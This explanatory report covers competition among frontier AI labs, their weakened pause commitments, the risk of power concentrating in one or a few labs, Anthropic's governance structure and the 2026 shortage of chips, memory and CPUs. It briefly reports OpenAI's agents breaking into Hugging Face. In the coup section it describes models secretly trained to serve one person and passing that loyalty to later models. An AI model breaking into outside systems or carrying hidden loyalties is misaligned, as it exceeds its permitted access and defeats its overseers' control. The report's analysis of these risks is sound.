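All of this takes the 10% as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. Five labs that each have a 2% risk of causing a disaster are slightly safer together than one careless lab with a 10% risk. The risk may also depend on how many powerful systems people build rather than how many companies build them. A merged lab that continued all five labs' projects would keep much of their combined risk.

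### Stolen models

A thief needs to copy the weights, or trained parameters, of only one lab's model to run it without the developer's safeguards. If five labs each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 23%. A deliberate thief would have a better chance, because they could choose the lab with the weakest defences.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably more help from government security agencies. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Some weak points also grow with an organisation's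 size, because every employee and building offers a way in.

In the example above, one lab would be safer than five unless being the only target raised its yearly risk from 5% to more than 23%. The size of the increase would depend on who was trying to steal from it. Forethought expects merging to do more to stop criminals and small states than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive. Merging could also lead China to combine its own labs and speed up, so the race might continue with fewer entrants.

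Nobody outside the labs knows how well they guard their models now. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it. According to Anthropic (2026), the research institute RAND considers its highest security standard "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable attackers, and RAND thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Governments could give that help to several labs as well as to one, so security is a weaker reason to merge labs than it seems.

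Labs have not always tightened security. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in May 2025 the company stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic thought that few employees could steal a model, and that the standard was aimed at a different danger, large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards. It did not give competition as a reason.

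### How rivals could make each other safer

Labs have a commercial reason to be careful when buyers want reliable models and can recognise them. Forethought adds that labs may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and that they have a motive to examine each other's systems. For example, researchers at Amazon, which has its own models, found the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. But rivals also have reason to exaggerate the faults they find, so somebody with less at stake needs to check their findings.

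Customers are less able to reward safety when they can't see it. They notice quickly if a model deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. Competition on safety should therefore be better at preventing ordinary faults than rare disasters that harm other people.

Several labs could also try different safety methods. Anthropic has developed safety classifiers, Google DeepMind has made commitments on monitoring its models, and Meta has added rules about loss of control. The *AI Safety Index* reports that its experts were unimpressed by these efforts. Some also criticised the industry's reliance on interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and on reading models' written reasoning, because both can detect a problem without preventing it. Having several labs adds less variety if they all rely on the same methods.

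Staff have more power when there are other labs to work for. A safety researcher who objects to a release can threaten to quit and still do frontier research elsewhere, and the company would lose that researcher to a competitor. Anthropic began when a group of researchers left OpenAI, which also added another competitor.

### Have labs raised each other's standards?

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out which safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. The policy was meant partly to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would adopt similar rules. Two and a half years later, Anthropic judged that this had partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies had introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Other hopes had failed.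 The tests were too ambiguous to convince anyone that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the US government had done little.

Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, and regulation could also explain the resemblance. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and companies subject to the same rules will write similar documents even if they ignore each other. OpenAI (2026), for example, presented its Frontier Governance Framework in May as an account of how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

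The first frameworks came before these laws, which suggests that rivalry deserves some of the credit. But governments were already asking for voluntary promises, and many labs signed a set of them at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also traces the idea of responsible scaling policies to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. So the labs may have been copying METR's idea as well as each other.

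By June 2026, four of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) still had no published safety framework. Mistral is based in Europe, where the rules are strictest, and competes with Anthropic and OpenAI for customers, but neither regulation nor competition had made it publish one. It came last in the rankings. xAI had a framework but still got a failing grade, partly because the framework didn't tie decisions about release to dangerous test results.

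On 12 September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, although no law required it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that they have less access than Altman had promised. A rival's example seems to have prompted Altman's promise quickly, but OpenAI said it was meeting commitments made under a White House accord and didn't mention the promise.

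### Promises to stop

Labs have been less willing to copy each other's promises to stop. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying it may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions limit what OpenAI can change, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

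Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised to pause development, whatever other labs did, if its safeguards fell too far behind its models' capabilities. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if one lab paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

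Besides competition, Anthropic blamed the ambiguous tests, the political climate and security requirements that no company could meet alone. It loosened the promise in anticipation of what its rivals might do, acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Critics felt misled. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

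Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps that lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match them or delay until it can. If one competitor finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to equal it, but won't necessarily delay anything. When a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This resembles the race in which every team knows the others' strength, where the size of the lead limits how cautious the leader can be.

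The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the companies' own documents support this finding. The same labs improved in other ways. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and Anthropic began using stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. Competition seems to have worn away the promises that could make a lab fall behind, while leaving room for more testing and paperwork, which take relatively little time.

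In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to make a shared slowdown possible. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. Berkowitz suggests that they may also have wanted to avoid a harsher crackdown by Congress.

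A lab can still pause development on its own after something has gone wrong. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only days before.

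## Would one or two labs hold too much power?

Merging the labs would end the race between them, but it would also put the most capable AI under one group of managers. People usually object to monopolies because they charge too much, but with AI there is also the risk that whoever controls the best systems would need very few other people's cooperation to get what they want.

### Fewer people to persuade

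Nobody runs a company or a country alone. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to carry out the cancellation. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. Companies depend on their staff in a similar way. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. (Here the staff protected their leader from the people meant to oversee him, so staff power doesn't always restrain whoever is at the top.)

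Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, leaders will have ordinary reasons to use it, because it is cheaper and faster. But replacing people with AI also leaves fewer people who could refuse.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real people's choices aren't independent. Soldiers who see others obeying are more likely to obey, so one in 23,000 is too low. But a large plot would still be much harder to keep secret than a small one.

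Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state orders that military and government AI systems obey the head of state personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at a lab trains a model to look as if it serves its users while it works for one person. The army and the government then buy copies, and the model may pass its loyalty on to the later models it helps to build.
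- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons.

If there are several labs, an army can buy from more than one and use one lab's model to inspect another's. A rival with an equally good model also removes the advantage of exclusive access. Having several labs helps less against a head of state who uses the army to seize power, because a head of state commands the army whoever supplies its software.

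More labs also means more people who could try something like this. That is a reason to want labs of similar strength, so that the others could resist any lab that tried.

The public could also lose power without anyone planning it. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, and little from taxes on wages, has less reason to care what its citizens want.

The paper recommends that labs train their models to refuse to help with coups, and that outside experts test those models for secret loyalties. A model that refuses unlawful orders could provide some of the checks that would be lost if AI replaced soldiers and police officers, but whoever controls its training could train it to stop refusing. Soldiers and police officers are still people in 2026, so the argument is about what AI could make possible later and who will control it by then.

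### Why power might change its holder

In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the One Ring offers its owner control over the rest of the world and corrupts anyone who uses it. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues that a single successful AGI project could similarly corrupt the people who run it, even if they begin with good intentions.

People behave well partly because they depend on others, who can stop buying from them, stop working with them, vote them out or take them to court. A person with enough power can ignore all of this. Cotton-Barratt adds that such a project would attract people who want power, and that its leaders would have an excuse for keeping that power, because they could always hand it over later but couldn't then take it back.

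Cotton-Barratt also objects to such power even if its holder never abuses it, because everyone else would live "at their sufferance". Like a slave with a kind master, people would lack what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody can interfere in your life whenever they like.

Cotton-Barratt offers no data on how power changes people, and says the theory came from thinking about the question and asking language models about existing theories. One counterargument is that rulers are often cruel because they are afraid, so a completely secure ruler could be generous. That may be true of some people, but nobody could test it on a particular person before handing over the power, or take the power back if that person turned out to be cruel.

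The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be unavoidable, or the best option available, but wants the people who choose it to know what they are giving up. He thinks having several projects would ease much of the worry, though a small number could collude.

### Should the West merge its projects?

Forethought looked at this choice in more detail in its research note on a single Western AGI project, weighing model theft, racing and the concentration of power. It reached no clear conclusion on whether a merger would make theft more or less likely.

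The effect of a merger on racing is also uncertain. Teams inside a merged project might still compete, and regulation could slow down separate companies. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead over China, and with a long lead, the US could slow down at the most dangerous point and still stay ahead. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and it might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause.

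Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any one lab has now, and no Western rival would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would be under less pressure to sell its best AI widely and cheaply, so everyone outside it would be weaker by comparison. It would also be closer to the government, because the president could give a single project much more attention than each of five, and the project and the state would become less independent of each other.

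Forethought's best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad" because of this concentration, but it calls the guess very uncertain. It lists several ways it could be wrong:

- Governments might be unable to protect several labs from theft, or to regulate the race between them.
- China might be too short of chips to speed up in response.
- Somebody might design a single project with checks that really hold.
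- The danger from AI itself might be large enough to outweigh the danger from the people who control it.

Much of the disagreement probably comes down to the last of these. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a merger would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, the merger removes two percentage points of risk and adds three. If it starts at 40%, the merger removes eight and adds three. Forethought's note puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which it describes as lower than many people's estimate. Somebody who puts it much higher could accept everything else in the note and still favour a merger.

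Forethought disagrees with the view that a merger is inevitable and so should be started early and done well. It argues that rising training costs will reduce the number of labs, but that two can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. One lab might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, but a government could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute. Governments will want to be involved for national security reasons, but they can do that through contracts. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 has since shown that the US government can control what a private lab releases without owning the lab.

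Forethought also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well governments manage them. It would prefer a good version of either arrangement to a bad version of the other.

### The case for one public project

Several private labs may be harder to hold to account than one public project. Voters can remove the government that runs a public project, legislators can cut the project's budget and question its managers, and courts can review its decisions. A private lab answers mainly to its owners and customers. Few overseers understand frontier AI, and if there were only one project, they could all focus on it.

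Most of that expertise is currently inside the labs. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez point out that labs decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much the public learns. They propose new public-interest institutions, not a single project. These institutions would have permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists, and could do frontier research and advise regulators without working for a lab.

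Rivalry alone doesn't solve the problem either, because each of five competing labs would still be a problem if no government could restrain it. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises an argument by the writer Alex Chalmers that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate the parties, set limits and step in when something goes wrong.

A public project could have limits on its power built in. In one design that Forethought describes, the project would train the basic models and test their safety, then share them with many companies that would adapt them and compete to sell access. The law could bar the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media, and could require it to publish what its models can do.

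The limits are hard to maintain. A lab with competitors sells its best model because it would otherwise lose customers. A monopoly lacks that pressure, so a legal duty to sell works only as long as somebody enforces it. Forethought has seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). If the government had owned the lab, there would have been no company to refuse or to sue. An official might have refused, but the government could have replaced that official. On the other hand, nobody elected Anthropic to decide how an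 army may use AI, and Congress could have set the same limits by law.

### Are three labs three centres of power?

The number of labs is a poor measure of concentration if their sizes are very unequal. Suppose one lab has 91% of the market and nine others have 1% each. Du's measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is then 8,290. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is 1.2. Du's figure of 2,086 for early 2026 is equivalent to 4.8 equal-sized firms, so AI sales are fairly well spread among firms.

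Sales may be the wrong measure, though, because the dangers that Davidson and his co-authors describe depend on who has the most capable model and enough compute to run many copies of it. A lab with a third of the market could still be far ahead with a model it had not released. Compute may also end up more concentrated than sales, with two labs holding most of it.

Labs also share suppliers. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, but still depends on Nvidia. Its president said "we need Nvidia, there's no question about it" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Anthropic has signed leases for $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). PitchBook (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract to rent compute from SpaceX, a rival, has a 90-day termination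 clause.

Some suppliers are also lenders and shareholders. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the same time. It had already agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing, and the purchase used half of that.

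An investor with a stake in two rivals has less reason to want them to compete. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic, every dollar of profit Gemini took from Anthropic would cost Google ten cents. Amazon is in a similar position. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports the size of both companies' stakes.

Neither company can use its stake to outvote Anthropic's managers, because the shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Their influence comes from what they supply, and that influence is limited too. SpaceX would lose Anthropic's rent if it ended the contract, though during a shortage of compute it would probably find another tenant.

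Collusion is also easier in a small group because there are fewer pairs of rivals to hold to an agreement, with only three pairs among three labs but 45 among ten. If the labs secretly agreed to withhold their best models from the public, together they would have much of the power that a single lab would have.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Power can also be concentrated inside a lab. Anthropic had to publish its arrangements when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as follows:

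| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

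Classes F and T have one share each. According to the filing, owners of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share votes as most of the founders wish, so four people can decide almost anything that goes to ordinary shareholders. If there is no majority, it follows the split among Class A votes. Issuing more stock doesn't weaken it. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

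The founders each have about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The donations will spread their wealth but won't reduce their control, because a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the deciding vote.

The trust is meant to be a check on them. Its five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the filing, are for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to general corporate governance but not to AI safety.

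So seven founders and at most five trustees have nearly all the formal power over one of the three leading labs. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It argues that ordinary shareholders might push it to cut spending on safety, and that this structure lets the founders refuse. The structure also protects the founders if the shareholders are right, and Cotton-Barratt worries about this kind of insulation from outside pressure.

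Customers, employees, courts and rival labs can still put pressure on Anthropic. Employees have a lot of leverage as long as Anthropic needs them to build its models. If AI took over their work, pressure from rivals and courts would matter more.

### Builders and governors

Heads of labs say they dislike this concentration too. In February 2026, Dario Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with it and that it had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He thought there was some randomness in who had ended up leading the companies.

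In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) presented the future as a choice between power held by a few and power that people share. That month, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, he compared the pursuit of AGI to Tolkien's ring and said OpenAI did not want "to have all the power". PC Gamer (2026) questioned why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was democratic control.

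In September, Brockman told Stratechery that the "broad distribution of power" was part of OpenAI's mission. He was talking about AI that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and said it was very important that a small number of labs not keep this ability to themselves forever. OpenAI also earns money by distributing its models widely. Its mission and its business would conflict if a model were worth more to OpenAI in private use than on sale.

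Anthropic adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. (Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation.) Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects less to the decision than to the company's belief that "the decision was theirs to make". He argues that a lab that controls access to the frontier can come to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder.

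Any company has to decide what customers may do with its product, and Anthropic has good reason to stop rivals from copying its work. The secrecy is harder to defend, because customers who don't know they are getting worse answers can't complain or switch to another lab. Anthropic's retreat suggests that outside pressure still works, at least when the researchers affected know about a policy and can criticise it publicly.

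Konwinski wants a research commons, a shared institution where scientists from universities and companies could work on frontier AI in the open. He argues that mistakes would come to light sooner if more people could look for them, as happened in medicine and aviation. He expects even a well-funded commons to have less money than the largest labs, and hopes this would push its researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. The commons would still need frontier-scale compute, which he describes as increasingly scarce.

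## How short is compute, and why does supply not catch up?

Renting a B200, one of Nvidia's newer accelerators, cost about four times as much in late November 2026 as in early March. Buyers also waited months for memory and for CPUs, the processors that run ordinary software. By the end of November, some rents were falling and a few companies had more servers than they needed, so the shortage may be easing for some buyers. But the factories that could end it take years to build.

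### What it costs to rent a chip

The H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, is still widely used. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), renting one on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, almost 40% more. Many buyers couldn't get any at that price. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Some renewed old H100 contracts at the price agreed two or three years earlier, although chips normally lose value as better ones come out. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals itself, so it benefits from a busy market, but other price records show the same rise.

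Rents for newer chips rose faster. In April, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, by the venture investor Tunguz (2026), cited a Bank of America projection that demand would exceed supply through 2029. The table below lists hourly rents for a B200 from Tunguz; Akash Network (2026), a cloud computing marketplace; the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*; and EconoTimes (2026), in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*.

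| Date in 2026 | B200 rent per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | Tunguz |
| April | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| August | $6.22 | Akash Network |
| Early September | $6.75 | 정 |
| 28 November | $9.52 | EconoTimes |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some come from completed deals and others from advertised prices. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the advertised price of an H100 at $3.53 an hour, nearly 30% above the price in completed deals. That gap is too small to explain a fourfold rise.

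Older chips have been easier to get. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares advertised prices from October 2024 and November 2026. The median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because more expensive models joined the group. The median for the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the price of still older chips fell.

At $9.52 per chip per hour, a gigawatt of compute (400,000 chips) would cost about $33 billion a year, nearly three times the usual long-term price of $12 billion. Labs pay less than that for most of their compute because they get it through four- or five-year contracts. The hourly price is closer to what they would pay for extra chips at short notice.

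### How much compute the world adds

In his August interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel estimated that the world would add 30 gigawatts of compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. He thought 80 gigawatts was the most anyone could expect in 2028. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate of similar growth in shipments of new AI chips, from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. According to Dylan Patel, the newest chips also do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so computing power is growing faster than electricity use.

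This is rapid growth, but the leading labs have been growing faster. OpenAI and Anthropic are each roughly tripling their compute every year. If each had six gigawatts at the end of 2026 and kept tripling, each would have 18 a year later and 54 by the end of 2028. Together they would have to add 72 gigawatts in 2028, about as much as the whole world is expected to add that year. Dylan Patel doubts that they can get that much unless they pay far higher rents.

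Memory is also scarce. SemiAnalysis found that, of two common types of computer memory, one cost about four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as a year before, and the other about five times as much. In August, Tunguz reported that contract prices for the solid-state drives used in data centres had risen 80% in one quarter, and that the memory maker Micron's prices for working memory had risen more than 60%. The increases have become smaller, but prices haven't fallen. The research firm TrendForce, which Akash Network cites, expected server memory prices to rise another 13% to 18% in the third quarter and to keep rising through the second half of 2027.

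High memory prices also delayed new compute. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, which made new data centres less profitable. Some operators postponed or abandoned their plans, so there were fewer chips to rent and rents rose further. In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that server makers were still raising prices, adding as much as 45% months after customers had signed contracts.

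### Why agents need CPUs

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. The model runs on an accelerator and writes a change to the code. A CPU then compiles the program and runs its tests, and the model reads the results and tries again. A company that runs thousands of agents needs enough CPUs to run thousands of test environments. If it has too few, its agents have to wait, and some of its expensive accelerators may sit idle.

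A server for training models traditionally had one CPU for every eight accelerators. In Tom's Hardware's *CPU requirements for AI workloads are multiplying* (2026), Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, says the ratio is already one for every four and could reach one for one as companies use more agents. A gigawatt of capacity with 400,000 accelerators would then need 100,000 CPUs instead of 50,000, and 400,000 if the ratio reached one for one. Intel sells CPUs, so it has an interest in predicting high demand, but it also had billions of dollars of orders it couldn't fill.

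In February, Evertiq (2026) reported that Intel had warned some Chinese customers to expect waits of up to six months, and that some AMD processors took eight to ten weeks. By spring, server CPUs typically took six months, according to Tom's Hardware. In June, Fusion Worldwide's *Server CPU Shortage 2026* (2026) listed waits of 8 to 22 weeks, and six to eight months in parts of Asia. It also reported that Intel's distributors were filling only about 40% of their yearly backlog and that AMD's server chips were effectively sold out for the rest of 2026. Fusion trades in scarce chips and wants buyers to hurry, but the waiting times it reports are close to those in the other two sources.

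Server CPU prices also rose, by 10% to 20% in the weeks after March, and analysts expected a further 8% to 10% in the second half of the year. In July, *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026) reported an increase of more than 40%. The deals with Chinese customers guaranteed the number of chips for about a year but not their price, which suggests that the buyers worried more about getting no chips than about overpaying. By November, according to Ferreira, the memory shortage had tripled the cost of servers that combine CPUs with a lot of memory.

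Tunguz reports that Intel's average price for a server CPU rose 27% in a year while it sold fewer. Intel was turning away orders, so sales fell because of short supply rather than weak demand. Zinsner pointed out that part of the price increase came from customers choosing larger processors.

Agents are only one reason for the CPU shortage. RTÉ reported in February that too many of Intel's chips were coming out defective. AMD has its CPUs made at TSMC, which was giving priority to AI chips. Some Chinese customers had also bought CPUs early to lock in memory prices before they rose again. Intel responded by moving production from PC processors to server processors. It expected PC sales to fall by more than a tenth in 2026, so the AI boom is also affecting people who buy ordinary computers.

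The shortage may be worse than companies admit. *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) cites an industry source who said some firms avoid discussing which parts they lack because they fear suppliers will send those parts to other customers.

### What one gigawatt needs

A gigawatt of compute requires roughly 230,000 wafers, most of them for memory chips. TSMC and the memory makers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on these wafers, and only ASML makes the machines. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors that steer the light in each machine.

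After the wafers are finished, a process called advanced packaging joins the processors to their memory. A data centre also needs CPUs, power and a site, however many accelerators it has.

People disagree about how long each part of the chain would take to expand. In April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Dwarkesh Patel in *TPU competition, why we should sell chips to China* that the industry could expand any part of chip production within two or three years. Dylan Patel is less optimistic about lithography.

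| Input | What it does | How quickly supply can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | Become processors and networking chips | Two to three years, according to Huang |
| Memory wafers | Become the memory that supplies the processors | TrendForce expects prices to rise until at least late 2027 |
| Packaging | Joins processors to memory | Two years of repeated doubling ended the worst shortage |
| EUV machines | Print the finest patterns on wafers | Two to three years for Huang; about 100 machines a year by 2030 for Dylan Patel |
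| Mirrors | Steer light inside EUV machines | Dylan Patel expects no crash programme before 2029 |
| CPUs | Run tools and test environments | Up to six months for delivery, longer in parts of Asia |
| Power and site | House, cool and run the servers | Longer than chip factories, according to Huang |

A factory can make more AI chips by making fewer chips for phones and PCs. Dwarkesh Patel cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would use 60% of the output of TSMC's three-nanometre process in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If total output stayed the same, that shift would produce 43% more AI wafers. Switching the remaining 14% from other customers to AI would increase AI wafer output by only another 16%, and any further growth would have to come from new factories.

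### Why a boom takes years to reach the mirror maker

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that spending about $6 billion on chip factories buys the capacity to make one more gigawatt of AI chips every year. He assumes that each gigawatt brings in $100 billion of AI revenue a year. Over five years, the first gigawatt runs for five years, the next for four, and so on, which gives 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion of revenue. Even if half of that went to other costs, the remainder would be more than 100 times the original investment.

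His revenue figure is probably too high for now. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion per gigawatt, which is more than most. Even at that rate, each dollar spent on the factory leaves over $60 of revenue after the same allowance for other costs. Dwarkesh Patel therefore finds it hard to believe that nobody will pay for more mirrors.

Dylan Patel agrees that the money will eventually bring more supply, but he compares the supply chain to a whip, whose tip moves well after the hand. When customers buy more AI, a lab signs a contract for more compute. The cloud company then orders servers, Nvidia orders more wafers, TSMC decides whether to build a factory and orders machines from ASML, and ASML asks Zeiss for more mirrors. If each company takes six months to become convinced, Zeiss hears about the boom two and a half years after it began, and only then can it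 start to expand. Early in 2026, Zeiss didn't think it would need to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year. By August it was planning to reach that number by the end of the decade, and Patel thought it should plan for more.

The company that has to build a factory also doesn't receive the $50 billion. TSMC is paid for wafers and Zeiss for mirrors, at prices that may have changed little since the boom began. If they expanded and demand then collapsed, both would be left with expensive, empty buildings. Memory makers have particular reason to be careful, because they have overbuilt before and lost billions of dollars when prices fell. Some of today's orders may also be temporary. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies buying hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which raises prices further. A supplier far up the supply chain can't easily tell these orders from lasting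 demand.

A lab could pay Zeiss to make more mirrors, and Dylan Patel thinks $10 billion would make a difference, but the mirrors would be of little use unless somebody also paid ASML, TSMC, the memory makers and the power companies to expand. He expects the whole chain to need about $2 trillion of investment in 2027, when the labs will have only hundreds of billions in revenue and many other uses for it. He doubts that anyone will make such an offer in 2026, 2027 or 2028. He suggests that an investor who could persuade ASML to sell an EUV machine for $400 million should keep it and resell it later for more than $1 billion.

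Huang responds by telling suppliers about the demand directly instead of waiting for orders to reach them. He says he spends much of his time explaining to the heads of other companies how large he expects the AI market to become. Nvidia backs these forecasts with almost $100 billion of commitments to buy chips, memory and packaging. Suppliers that believe him can start building earlier.

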